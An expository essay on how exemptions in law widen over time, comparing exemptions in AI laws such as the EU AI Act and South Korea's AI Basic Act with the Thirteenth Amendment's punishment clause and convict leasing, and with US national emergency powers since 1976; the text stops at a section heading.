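# How exemptions in AI laws widen over time, and how to draft against it

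## What exemptions are and where AI laws contain them

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of artificial intelligence and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 2* sets out who must obey the law. It exempts, among others, the makers and users of AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. This exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries.

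A provision like this is called an exemption because it frees certain actors, purposes or activities from some or all of a law's duties. Most regulatory laws contain several exemptions, and many never cause trouble. Others come to cover much more than the legislators who voted for them had agreed to, and by then the people who rely on them have a strong interest in keeping them. Anyone who drafts an exemption in an AI law, or judges an existing one, needs some idea of how exemptions widen.

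### Four ways to lift a duty

The military clause is a scope exclusion, meaning an exemption that puts something outside the law so that none of the law's duties apply. A supplier who relies on the clause therefore does not have to tell a regulator, or keep a file under the Act to show why the clause applies. As a result, the supplier, who benefits from the exemption, is the first to judge whether a purpose is "exclusively" military.

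A partial exemption lifts some duties and leaves others. The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone markets them or puts them to use as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in cars, aircraft and some other products, because the EU means to write the requirements into each product's existing safety law. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, argue that for transport this moves the rules to other laws rather than exempting the products. Their argument holds as long as the EU does add the requirements to those laws.

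A waiver is permission, given case by case, not to meet a duty that otherwise applies. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave the chief AI officer of each US federal agency the power to waive the risk-management practices that the memorandum requires for high-impact systems. An official has to decide whether to grant each waiver, and that decision can leave a record.

An extension is permission to meet a duty later than the law says. The Seoul law professor Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, records that Colorado moved the start of its AI Act from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying the EU's high-risk rules by up to 16 months. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT plans something similar in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*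 (2025). The duties begin on time, but the ministry plans a grace period of at least a year for fines, so a company that complies late during that period would not be fined, even though it has no formal extension.

### Why legislators grant exemptions

The EU gave its reasons for the military exemption in Recital 24, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. According to Constantino and van der Linden, the first reason is that the EU's legal power is limited. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states, and the Commission apparently wanted to avoid a court fight over the EU's legal powers.

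The reach of that limit is disputed. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a judgment of October 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that the treaty does not make EU law inapplicable merely because a state is protecting its national security. Constantino and van der Linden argue from this that the treaty never obliged the EU to exempt security AI. The case concerned telecommunications companies that stored and processed personal data for the state's purposes, so it probably supports their argument more strongly for private suppliers than for software that an intelligence service builds and runs itself. The dispute matters to drafters because a legal bar on regulating and a preference not to regulate justify exemptions of different width.

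Another reason for exemptions is secrecy. Recital 24 understandably cites the "operational needs" of national-security work, since a testing file or an incident report can reveal what a system can do and where it fails. The recital also notes that national law already applies to the security services and public international law to the armed forces. Constantino and van der Linden find this fairly convincing for the Netherlands, where a 2017 statute already requires the intelligence service to attend to the quality of its data and the reliability of its algorithms. They find it much less convincing for states whose services have a questionable record, because those states get the same freedom. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faults, and Constantino and van der Linden worry about security systems that nobody has properly tested against attack.

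Research exemptions are meant to keep duties designed for products from stopping experiments that would never reach a customer. The EU AI Act therefore exempts AI built solely for scientific research and development, and most research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

Many of the smaller exemptions are meant to reduce costs, especially the cost of obeying two laws on the same subject. The amended EU AI Act instructs the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit certain duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. The other law must protect people at least as well, and the overall level of protection must not fall. The draft decree from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT is more direct. A company that has met its duties under the country's law on digital medical products, for example, counts as having met the matching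 duties under the AI law.

A sponsor who is short of a majority can also win votes by offering an exemption, which costs the sponsor no money and has its effects later. Park describes a similar trade in South Korea, though there the science ministry offered regulation. The ministry mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting the AI industry, and wanted it fast, so it combined promotion and regulation in a single bill to give each camp something. Its officials have implied informally that they could not have won over activist organisations and progressive lawmakers without the regulatory part. Park is not a neutral observer, having advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU's approach, but the parliamentary minutes are consistent with this account. In December 2024 the chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee said that the National Assembly should pass the bill first and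 deal with its unfinished parts by amendment.

### Where the exemptions are

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It reports that exemptions comparable to the EU's military and security clause recur across the sample, but gives no count. The study deliberately excludes defence and national-security instruments, because governments often keep such rules unpublished and a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. The claim that exemptions recur is therefore an informed observation based on reading the laws rather than a measurement.

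Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded are in binding law. An exemption from a strategy paper has no legal effect, so the exemptions that matter for now are in the fairly small number of places that impose binding duties.

The EU's AI Act has two research exemptions as well as its security exemption. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) interprets the scientific research exemption narrowly, as not covering research aimed at a product. The Council of Europe, a separate body of 46 states, has an AI treaty with its own security exemption, which a December 2023 draft limited to "essential" interests. In the United States, which the twenty-jurisdiction study does not cover, the budget office's rules for federal agencies exclude national security systems, meaning government information systems for intelligence, military or closely related functions. Park lists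 Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico among the countries with general AI bills before their legislatures, so more drafters will soon have to decide what to exempt.

South Korea's AI law has a security exemption similar to the EU's. The AI Basic Act, also called the AI Framework Act in English, passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, Article 4(2) exempts AI systems developed and deployed exclusively for national defence or security. Other public bodies are not exempt when they develop, provide or use AI in a business-related context. In its summary of the draft decree, the ministry notes beside the exemption that the EU has one too.

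The Korean exemption differs in that the Act leaves the choice of qualifying systems to a presidential decree. Article 2 of the Ministry of Science and ICT's draft decree sets out the defence and security tasks that count. A government can revise a decree without going back to parliament, so the executive whose agencies benefit from the exemption partly controls how wide it is. The draft's transparency rules can be loosened in a similar way. They excuse companies from telling people that they are dealing with AI where this is obvious or the use is purely internal, and they let the ministry add exceptions by notice as the technology changes.

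### How an exemption widens

An exemption widens when it comes to cover more in practice than legislators agreed to when they granted it. A loophole is an exemption that someone uses for conduct the law was meant to reach. The two often occur together, but a badly drafted exemption can be a loophole from its first day without widening, and a legislature can widen an exemption openly, after proper debate, for reasons most people would accept.

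*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes firms that arrange to stay outside the EU law's scope from firms that arrange to qualify for one of its exemptions. For example, a firm could organise commercial work as research and development to claim the research exemption, contrary to the exemption's purpose. This is a loophole when one firm uses it, but the exemption has widened if regulators let the practice stand and other firms adopt it.

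An exemption can widen in four ways. To compare them, suppose a country requires safety tests for all AI systems but exempts those its armed forces use to defend its territory, on the understanding that a military inspector will review each one.

- Reinterpretation of the words: government lawyers advise that defending the territory includes watching demonstrations near army bases.
- Reclassification of more people or activities as exempt: the government makes the customs service a branch of the armed forces, and the software that screens airline passengers no longer needs a test.
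- Amendment of the text: a budget bill inserts "and to keep public order" after "to defend its territory".
- Loss of the safeguards that came with the exemption: parliament stops paying for the inspector, and the exempt systems carry on without review.

Losing a safeguard widens an exemption even when no new system becomes exempt, because the legislators agreed to an exemption with an inspector, and an exemption without one grants more. Of the four ways an exemption can widen, only amendment has to change its wording, so a reader who checks only the statute will miss most widening.

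South Korea has already had a case very close to reinterpretation. In September 2025, four months before the AI Basic Act took effect, the science ministry published draft rules under it. Through what Park calls "aggressive interpretation", the ministry aimed to move deployers, the businesses that use an AI system in their own operations, from the group that bears duties to the group that the law protects. It used rulemaking rather than an amendment. The ministry was interpreting a definition, not an exemption, but the effect is nearly the same for a business that no longer has to comply. A presidential council has since told the ministry to work on amending the Act.

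Reclassification is easiest where the label is loosely defined. Constantino and van der Linden observe that "national security" has no uniform meaning in Europe and that people use it for secret services, military intelligence and even police intelligence units. Amendment can come early, as with the Korean Act, whose contents page (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) lists two amending acts dated before the law took effect.

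### Heavy use is not the same as widening

If war broke out and an army bought a hundred times as many targeting systems as before, the EU's military exemption would cover more systems but would not have widened, because legislators agreed to exempt that use. It would be more worrying if even one police force ran a former army system on a city's streets and claimed the same exemption.

Planned growth does not count as widening either. Under the amended EU AI Act, the Commission may eventually limit many duties for AI in products, and as long as it keeps to the conditions, it is doing what the legislators told it to do. It would be widening the exemption if it limited a duty for even a single product where the other safety law protects people less well than the Act does.

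The test is therefore what legislators agreed at the start, and someone has to establish that, perhaps decades later. The best evidence is the enacted text, followed by recitals, committee reports, sponsors' statements in debate, and any estimate of who would benefit. For example, Recital 24 of the EU AI Act states that a military system used for civilian or law-enforcement purposes, even temporarily, falls under the Act, so nobody can later argue that the EU had not considered police use.

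Often the record is less complete than that. Legislators may agree on a word without agreeing on its meaning. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* points out that the EU law does not define "product-oriented" research, although the limits of the scientific exemption depend on that term. Or legislators may agree mainly on the need to pass the law, as the Korean committee chairman more or less said. In such cases there is no firm starting point, and people can honestly disagree about whether an exemption has widened. Even with a perfect record of what legislators agreed, one would also need to know what the exemption covers today, which governments are least inclined to publish for military and security uses. A dated public list partly meets both needs. The Korean decree lists the defence and security tasks, so anyone can compare a later version with the first and see what the government has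 added.

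## Convict leasing and the punishment clause of the Thirteenth Amendment

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the United States in December 1865, with one exemption, which lawyers call the punishment clause. The amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude (forced labour more generally) "except as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been duly convicted". For some sixty years Southern states relied on this clause for convict leasing, in which a state or county hired out its prisoners to private mines, plantations, timber camps and railways and kept the rent. Most of the leased prisoners were Black. Many had been convicted of trivial offences, and in the worst camps more than a third died within a year. The wording of the clause did not change during this period and has not changed since.

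### Where the words came from

The punishment clause of the Thirteenth Amendment reused older wording. In 1784 Thomas Jefferson drafted a plan for the western territories that would have banned slavery there after 1800, except for people "duly convicted" of crimes, but the ban failed. Three years later Nathan Dane of Massachusetts put nearly the same exception into Article VI of the Northwest Ordinance, the law that organised the land north of the Ohio River. The historian Rebecca McLennan, in *Untangling the Nineteenth-Century Roots of Mass Incarceration*, suggests that the exception was probably meant to protect masters who had bought British convicts. Britain had sent about 55,000 convicts to its North American colonies, where masters bought them at auction for terms of seven to fourteen years.

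The new states of the region copied the wording. Woodward-Burns (2025), in *For the Punishment of Crime*, counts fifteen state constitutions with a punishment clause before the Civil War. By 1865 almost every Northern state ran its prisons on forced labour, and McLennan argues that a ban with no exemption would have made most state prisons unconstitutional. Congress therefore had a practical reason to include some exemption.

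Congress had narrower wordings to choose from. In December 1863 Representative James Wilson of Iowa proposed an amendment that banned slavery outright and allowed involuntary servitude "only as a punishment for crime". *Slavery Under the Thirteenth Amendment* (Wallenstein 2016) traces this distinction to Iowa's constitution, which Wilson had helped to write. The next month Senator John Henderson of Missouri offered a version whose exception for punishment covered both slavery and servitude. On 17 February 1864, according to a Heritage Foundation essay, Senator Lyman Trumbull of Illinois presented the version closest to the final text, a revision of Henderson's proposal that largely followed the Northwest Ordinance.

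Charles Sumner of Massachusetts, one of the Senate's leading abolitionists, objected on 8 April, telling the Senate that "there is an implication from those words that men may be enslaved" as punishment. He wanted to declare all persons equal before the law, "so that no person can hold another as a slave", and to give Congress the power to enforce this everywhere. His text had no exemption and probably needed none, because it did not mention involuntary servitude and so did not restrict ordinary prison labour. Either Wilson's wording or Sumner's would have kept Northern prisons lawful without an exception that could be read to cover slavery.

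Senator Jacob Howard of Michigan replied to Sumner that the public and the courts "perfectly well understood" the old phrase. The Senate passed Trumbull's text with little further attention to the clause.

### A concession or a habit

In *The Thirteenth Amendment's Punishment Clause* (2022), the law professor Michele Goodwin argues that senators from slaveholding states fought shrewdly for a compromise that would let slavery continue after the war. She points out that Henderson owned slaves, that the Senate rejected less sweeping alternatives, and that Southern senators still had considerable influence in 1864. If she is right, the clause is a classic concession that the sponsors granted to win votes and the other side later exploited.

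The evidence for a bargain is thin. The Confederate states of the Deep South had no senators in Washington in 1864. The slave-state senators whom Goodwin quotes at most length, Lazarus Powell and Garrett Davis of Kentucky, opposed the amendment and offered hostile alternatives, one of which would have barred Black people from citizenship. Kentucky and Delaware then refused to ratify it. If the exception was meant to win these senators over, it failed. Wilson's draft also contained the exception before Henderson wrote his. Goodwin acknowledges that the record of the deliberations is limited and that the drafters published no papers on them, so a private understanding remains possible, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

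The record better supports the explanation that the clause's wording was inherited. The historian Patrick Rael, in *Demystifying the 13th Amendment and Its Impact on Mass Incarceration* (African American Intellectual History Society), writes that the clause drew little discussion largely because it was not new. According to Woodward-Burns, Howard also noted that familiar wording could help win ratification in the Midwestern legislatures, whose votes Congress could not compel. The sponsors apparently kept the old wording because it was easy to pass, and its familiarity meant they did not have to explain it.

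Woodward-Burns goes further, arguing that Northern punishment clauses protected convicts. On this account, lawmakers in the Midwest used them to distinguish convicts, who were mostly white, from slaves. A state could make a convict work, but nobody could own him, hold him for life merely because of the conviction, or claim his children. A 1796 reprint of the Northwest Ordinance summed up the first part of Article VI as "No slavery is permitted." Complaints about conditions also helped persuade Indiana to take its prison back from private contractors in the mid-1850s.

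The protection existed in law but did little in practice. By Woodward-Burns's own account, Ohio leased convicts to outside businesses from 1835 and let its penitentiary lease them to the highest bidder from 1854. McLennan describes Northern prisons where guards could legally maim prisoners, and reports that Illinois leased its entire prison population to one contractor, Samuel Buckmaster, for twenty years. The Northern history does establish that many members of Congress would have associated the clause with prisons they knew, where most inmates were white.

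Before ratification was complete, some Southerners had a different use in mind for the exemption. Sidney Andrews, an Illinois journalist whose reports Wallenstein quotes, toured Georgia and the Carolinas in 1865. A delegate to South Carolina's constitutional convention observed that the exemption might let a state restore slavery through its system of crimes and punishments. John T. Morgan, a former Confederate general, proposed in a Georgia newspaper that judges should be able to sell Black people convicted of certain crimes back into bondage. Ratification required at least five former Confederate states, and President Andrew Johnson had made it a condition of their return to Congress. Some of the states that completed ratification therefore had politicians who already read the exemption more widely than Howard did.

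### Black Codes and courthouse sales

The clause exempts punishment for crime, and the states decide what is a crime. Soon after ratification, according to the Washington Monthly (2021), the South's all-white legislatures passed laws, known as the Black Codes, that required Black people to work for white planters under year-long contracts. Leaving a contracted job was a crime, for which the state could jail a worker and then lease him to another white employer. Vagrancy laws made it a crime to be without work or a settled home, so the state could also jail and lease people who had no contract.

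The legislatures widened the exemption without changing the Amendment, by expanding what counted as a crime. A South Korean decree that added to the list of exempt defence tasks would work in a similar way, but anyone could see that it changed the exemption, whereas a vagrancy law looks like ordinary criminal law.

McLennan traces vagrancy laws to sixteenth-century England and notes that Northern cities tightened theirs before the Civil War to control the mobile poor. This made the Southern versions harder to challenge, since a court that struck down Georgia's vagrancy law would have cast doubt on Northern statutes as well.

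In Maryland, authorities sold convicted people instead of leasing them. Childs (2020), in *Except as Punishment for a Crime*, reprints December 1866 notices from the Annapolis Gazette advertising their public sale at the courthouse door. The county court had convicted one of them, Richard Harris, of larceny and sentenced him "to be sold as a slave" for six months. A white man named Elijah Rockhold bought Harriet Purdy, who was accused of taking a pair of boots, for a year. He paid $34, which the sheriff and the county kept. Davidson (2025), in *State Efforts To End Slavery Loophole Are Just The Start*, reports that prices for the five people sold that day ranged from $27 to $50.

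The Maryland court was applying an 1858 statute that required judges to sell "free negroes" convicted of larceny, so here the exemption preserved an old practice. The abolition clause in Maryland's 1867 constitution, unlike the one it replaced, has no exception for punishment.

### The Republican reading

James Gray Pope (2019), in *Mass Incarceration, Convict Leasing, and the Thirteenth Amendment*, makes the fullest case that these practices went beyond what Congress had agreed to. Pope argues that the clause has had two readings from the start. Democrats and former slaveholders held that a convicted person lost all of the Amendment's protection, so a state could sell him for life or lease him for a term. The Republicans who had framed the Amendment held that he was still protected against any servitude that was not really a punishment. Under their reading, a state could make him work to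 punish him, but not to raise revenue, enrich a private employer or keep Black workers in subjection.

Pope writes that Republicans acted on their reading within months of ratification, when Congress outlawed the early forms of leasing that singled out Black people. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 required the same punishments for citizens of every race, so the Maryland sales in December 1866, under a statute that named "free negroes", were probably already illegal. Earlier that year, Representative John Farnsworth had complained, in what Woodward-Burns describes as surprise, that states were using petty offences to return Black people to bondage.

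The next attempt dealt with laws that did not mention race. In January 1867 Representative John Kasson of Iowa introduced a resolution to declare what the clause meant. It would have allowed only imprisonment or similar restraint under the "immediate control of officers of the law" and ruled out all "unofficial control" of the prisoner. According to Wallenstein, the House passed the resolution by 121 votes to 25, and the Senate postponed it indefinitely. Pope attributes this to a shift in Republican strategy toward Black voting rights. The shift was defensible at the time, because Republicans could reasonably expect Black voters to elect legislatures that would not pass Black Codes. Congress soon passed the Reconstruction Acts, which put most of the former Confederacy under military rule until its states adopted new constitutions.

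The text the Senate received was weaker than Kasson's declaration. As reproduced by the Quill Project, an online archive of constitutional negotiations, the bill made it a felony to sell a person or to hold a person so sold, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. Its preamble says that the Constitution recognises no involuntary servitude except "to the law and to the officers of its administration". Pope describes the bill as a ban on race-neutral leasing, and its supporters may well have meant it as one. But the operative part mentions only sale, so a state that hired out prisoners without selling them could still have argued that the penalties did not apply.

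According to Pope, the Republican reading disappeared after Democratic paramilitaries ended Reconstruction by force. The governments that followed leased prisoners for decades without facing a serious challenge under the Thirteenth Amendment, and later courts took this lack of challenge as proof that the Democratic reading had always prevailed. Pope finds nothing in the text, the original meaning or the Supreme Court's decisions to stop a court from adopting the Republican reading today.

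The opposing view is that the text always allowed leasing, and slavery too. *Administrative Enslavement*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, cites the legal scholar Scott Howe for the strongest evidence. The exception applies grammatically to both slavery and servitude, and Howe found no one in Congress who gave it any other meaning while the Amendment was being proposed and ratified. In 1864 Sumner certainly thought the words could cover enslavement. In 1867, however, he said senators had supposed that the clause was "simply applicable to ordinary imprisonment". By then the sales in Annapolis were a scandal, and since he had voted for the clause, he had good reason to remember it as harmless.

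Howe's argument is persuasive on the word "slavery", because Wilson had shown Congress how to leave it out of the exception and Congress kept it. Pope's argument is better on the phrase "as a punishment for crime". The clause exempts servitude imposed as a punishment, and reading it to cover whatever a state does to a convict ignores that phrase. Whether the clause permitted convict leasing depends mainly on this phrase, since the lessees did not claim to own anybody.

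Northern practice is a problem for Pope's argument. Contractors in Ohio and Illinois had made money from convicts for decades under clauses with almost the same wording, and Ohio's prison directors wanted the revenue. If that wording forbade servitude for profit, many framers came from states that broke the rule. Kasson's test fits Northern practice better than a ban on profit does, because most Northern contractors brought their machines inside the prison walls, where the state kept custody, though Buckmaster's lease in Illinois would have failed the test. Most likely, Republicans in Congress had agreed to prison labour under state control, had not thought much about who profited, and had certainly not agreed to rebuild the South's workforce out of petty offenders. If so, Southern convict leasing did widen the exemption.

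### After Reconstruction

Small-scale leasing began while Republicans controlled Congress and the army still governed much of the South. Wallenstein describes John William Henry, who was born free in New Jersey and is probably the man behind the folk song about the steel driver. Virginia arrested him for a petty crime in 1866, sentenced him to ten years, and leased him to the Chesapeake and Ohio Railroad in 1868. He died in West Virginia in 1871. Pope's account of Reconstruction's violent end therefore explains the growth of large-scale leasing better than the start of leasing.

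In the year Henry died, Virginia's highest court decided *Ruffin v. Commonwealth*. Woody Ruffin, a prisoner hired out to the same railroad, had killed a guard, and the dispute was over where a court could try him. The judges held that the rights in Virginia's constitution belonged to free men, and that a convict was, for the time being, a "slave of the State". They did not decide the case on the Thirteenth Amendment, and one state's court could not settle the Amendment's meaning for the others. McLennan still thinks the decision and the Amendment together gave lawmakers explicit permission. *Slavery, the 13th Amendment, and Mass Incarceration*, a reply to Rael that the AAIHS also published, treats *Ruffin* as an open statement of how closely imprisonment was tied to slavery.

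Democrats who called themselves Redeemers took back the Southern state governments during the 1870s. McLennan writes that, beginning with Mississippi in 1876, they turned petty property offences into felonies, tightened the vagrancy and debt laws and expanded leasing. They also undid the Reconstruction governments' penal and police reforms, including North Carolina's programmes to rehabilitate prisoners.

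The number of people leased is hard to establish. Wallenstein estimates that the system directly affected tens of thousands, far fewer than the millions held under slavery, and notes that Louisiana's state prison alone had roughly 1,000 inmates in 1900. Counts of state prisoners also leave out people supplied by counties and local officers. In Alabama in the early twentieth century, for example, a white man named Robert Franklin, who made his living by rounding up Black workers, stopped John Davis on his way home. Davis ended up on a cotton plantation without a specific charge or a fixed term.

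Records of deaths are better. In Alabama, 20 percent of leased convicts died in the first year of the system, 35 percent in the second, and a higher share in the third. In South Carolina, 45 percent of the convicts who worked on one railroad in the late 1870s died within three years. Mississippi usually kept white convicts in prison and leased Black convicts, whose death rate was 17 percent in 1882, a typical year. Wallenstein collects these figures from several historians, and they cover different periods and kinds of work, so they can't be used to rank the states. McLennan gives a maximum of about 40 percent a year for the harshest camps. Nearly all the workers were young adults, whose death rate would ordinarily have been low.

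Part of the reason was financial. A slaveholder lost capital when a slave died, while a lessee lost only some labour and could ask for a replacement. "One dies, get another," a Southerner told a conference on charities in 1883. Rules that might have restrained the lessees also failed. Georgia's Reconstruction constitution banned whipping "as a punishment for crime", but the first lessee replied that the ban did not cover the internal discipline of the penitentiary. A later governor agreed, reasoning that the camps' whipping bosses were not agents of the state. Georgia thus treated forced labour under a private boss as punishment for crime, which the Amendment allowed, but did not treat the whipping that enforced it as punishment for crime, which the state constitution banned.

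### Who came to depend on it

Alabama's earnings from convict leasing are the best documented of any state's. Woodward-Burns reports that leasing brought the state up to a million dollars a year by 1912. This peak figure does not show how much of the budget depended on leasing, but the money mattered to a Southern government with little to spend. According to Woodward-Burns, lease income helped to pay for the growth of state administration across the South, while leased prisoners rebuilt the region's infrastructure. A legislator who wanted to end leasing had to replace the lost income and also pay to house the prisoners.

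Convict leasing financially benefited businesses and officials as well as the treasury. *White-on-Black Crime* (Meyn 2024) gives the conventional account, in which businesses paid the fines of convicts who could not afford them and took labour in exchange. Officers and court officials lived partly on fees, so they had a financial interest in each arrest. In 1908, Alabama officer Newton Eddings arrested Green Cottenham, and the court went through several charges before settling on vagrancy. It sentenced him to 30 days of hard labour. Cottenham could not pay the costs of his trial, part of which went to Eddings, who had also testified against him. The debt extended his 30 days to more than six months in a coal mine, with a quota of eight tons a day.

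Once an exemption produces income, the people who receive that income have a reason to widen the exemption. This incentive could operate without Southern racism, though racism made it far more destructive. When leasing first made Ohio's penitentiary profitable in the late 1830s, its directors endorsed longer sentences to get more work out of each prisoner. The Southern states also had a political motive, since the Redeemers won white votes by promising to suppress Black political ambitions.

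The people harmed by leasing had almost no way to object. Most were poor and in custody, and around the turn of the century the Southern states took the vote from nearly all their Black citizens. Black writers and activists, including Ida B. Wells and Mary Church Terrell, still attacked leasing as a kind of slavery. JSTOR Daily's *Race, Prison, and the Thirteenth Amendment* reports the historian Daryl Michael Scott's finding that such critics in the nineteenth century did not specifically blame the Amendment. They apparently blamed the leases, the courts and the white governments.

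### What ended leasing

The successful opposition came mostly from people whom leasing undercut. From the 1880s, McLennan writes, labour unions objected to competing with convicts, and manufacturers found that they could not match the prices of rivals who used them. Together they forced state after state to abolish contract labour in prisons. A federal study had valued the work of American prisoners in 1885–86 at almost $29 million, 85 percent of it outside the South, so the dispute was national, and Northern voters and factory owners favoured abolishing contract labour. By 1910 most states had banned or stopped the hire of prisoners to private firms. New Deal laws later ended what remained of the interstate trade in prison-made goods.

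The South moved more slowly and for partly different reasons. Wallenstein places the change in the first quarter of the twentieth century, when cars created a demand for better roads and states wanted their prisoners back to build them. Chain gangs replaced leasing, so the men now worked for the government, but they were still whipped and still mainly Black. A gang under public guards would have met Kasson's 1867 test, which hardly addressed cruelty. Alabama, the last state to lease prisoners, stopped in 1928.

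Davidson attributes the end of convict leasing to statutes and political pressure. No court ended it by narrowing the punishment clause, which remained as broad as before. In practice, the clause became more firmly established. *Administrative Enslavement* finds that for nearly a century federal courts have almost uniformly treated a conviction as enough to remove the Amendment's protection. Judges mostly said so in brief passages, without giving reasons, when dismissing claims from prisoners without lawyers, and other judges then cited those passages. The narrower readings come almost entirely from cases in which the prisoner had a lawyer. Since 2018, nine states have amended their constitutions to remove punishment clauses or otherwise ban forced labour.

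### How much the text explains

The exemption widened mainly through reclassification. Legislatures criminalized unemployment and leaving a job, and made small thefts more serious crimes, which brought more people within the exemption without changing its text. Reinterpretation supplied the justification, as "a punishment for crime" came to mean anything a state did with a convict. Safeguards also disappeared. The clause requires that a person be "duly convicted", but this gave little protection in a court that chose the charge after the arrest. Republicans had also assumed that public officers would keep control of prisoners, but leasing gave that control to private employers. The fourth route, amendment, was not used at the federal level.

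Rael argues that Jim Crow and mass incarceration would have happened with or without the clause. Several facts support him. The exemption never covered John Davis, who had no conviction, but he still worked on the plantation. No exemption covered debt peonage, in which an employer holds workers until they pay off what they owe, yet it also lasted for decades after the Civil War. A better clause would probably have protected few people in 1880 where local officials, juries and sheriffs favoured forced labour and the federal government had stopped interfering.

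The wording mattered more once somebody was willing to enforce the law. In the early twentieth century federal prosecutors and judges pursued peonage cases, with support from Booker T. Washington and others. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914) the Supreme Court ruled against an Alabama practice in which an employer paid a convict's fine and then held him to work off the debt. Prosecutors could win these cases because the law banned peonage. They had no comparable ban to use against a state that leased out prisoners it had sentenced to hard labour, though Kasson's declaration would have given them one.

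The collapse of enforcement therefore explains most of the growth of leasing between the 1870s and 1900, while the clause's wording better explains why the practice was so hard to challenge later. Wilson's version would have stopped a court from sentencing Richard Harris to be sold as a slave, but the legality of leasing would still have been arguable because his version allowed involuntary servitude. Wording on who could hold a prisoner, and for what purpose, might have helped most. Congress did not include it in 1864, when Howard thought the meaning was obvious, and in 1867 the Senate had other priorities.

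## Emergency powers in the United States since 1976

Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to stop emergency powers from continuing indefinitely. Unlike the punishment clause, which had no end date and required no review of how the states used it, the Act had a time limit, regular reviews and a way for Congress to overrule the president. Fifty years later, the United States has nearly 50 national emergencies in force. The oldest dates from 1979, and Congress has ended only one.

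### What a declaration unlocks

The US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so Congress supplies them by statute. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 statutory provisions with powers that the president can use only after declaring a national emergency. Some allow the president to shut down or take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and control domestic transport. Others are trivial. The Brennan Center, the think tank where Goitein works, mentions one that lets Coast Guard officials serve as notaries.

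A president who wants to redirect public money or restrict trade normally needs Congress to pass a law. An emergency declaration removes that need for whatever the 137 provisions cover, so it works as an exemption from ordinary lawmaking. Some of the provisions are also exemptions in the narrower sense of lifting a specific duty. One suspends a law barring the government from testing chemical and biological weapons on unwitting people. Another lifts minimum wage rates on federal construction projects. President George W. Bush used it in September 2005 in the area Hurricane Katrina had struck, and restored the rates eight weeks later.

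The Act does not define an emergency, so the president decides whether there is one. The EU's military exemption likewise lets those who benefit from it judge first whether it applies. Congress left the term open because nobody can list unforeseen crises in advance and a legislature of two chambers is often too slow to respond to them. Goitein describes the arrangement as giving the president extra legal freedom until the crisis passes or Congress has had time to act. The powers were supposed to be temporary, and that is the starting point for judging whether they have widened.

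### Four emergencies that nobody had ended

In 1973 a Senate special committee found four national emergencies still in effect. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the banking crisis of 1933, and Harry Truman another over the Korean War in 1950. Richard Nixon had declared two, one in 1970 over a postal strike that lasted about a week and one in 1971 over foreign trade and currency. All four stayed in effect without any president having to stretch the wording of a law, because no law made them end.

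Becky Little, writing for History.com, connects the committee's work to a wider loss of trust in the presidency. Congress was learning about Watergate, the bombing of Cambodia and COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign against domestic political groups. The National Emergencies Act, passed in 1976, ended the four old emergencies.

The Act had several safeguards for future emergencies. An emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it. Each house of Congress had to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. The president also had to report emergency spending to Congress. The strongest safeguard was a legislative veto, which let Congress cancel an executive act without the president's signature. A simple majority in each house could end any emergency this way, by passing a concurrent resolution.

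### How Congress lost its veto

The legislative veto in the National Emergencies Act lasted seven years, until *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the House of Representatives had used a legislative veto in the immigration laws to reverse a decision that let Jagdish Chadha, a former student, stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights in this way only by passing a law, which the president must have a chance to veto. The reasoning applied to every legislative veto, including the one in the National Emergencies Act.

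The ruling took away Congress's check and left the president's powers in place. In 1985 Congress amended the Act so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto. According to a staff memo in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Never-Ending Emergencies* (2023), this effectively removed Congress's ability to end an emergency unless the president agrees or both houses can override a veto. Congress could instead have made each emergency lapse unless both houses approved it.

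In *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*, the law professors Deeks and Eichensehr find it ironic that statutes meant to slow presidents down now let them act almost without resistance. Congress had granted the emergency powers on the understanding that a majority could stop their use, so losing the legislative veto widened the exemption. The 1985 amendment confirmed the loss, although Congress was fixing a constitutional defect and showed no sign of wanting to give presidents more power.

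A drafter can prepare for such a ruling by adding a clause that ends the powers if a court strikes down the veto. With that clause in place, Congress would have had to decide in 1983 whether it still wanted to grant the powers.

Congress never used the veto, so it is unknown whether it would have worked. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 declarations up to June 2026, only two of which came before *Chadha*. President Jimmy Carter made both during the Iranian hostage crisis, when few members of Congress would have wanted to stop him.

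### Renewals and missed reviews

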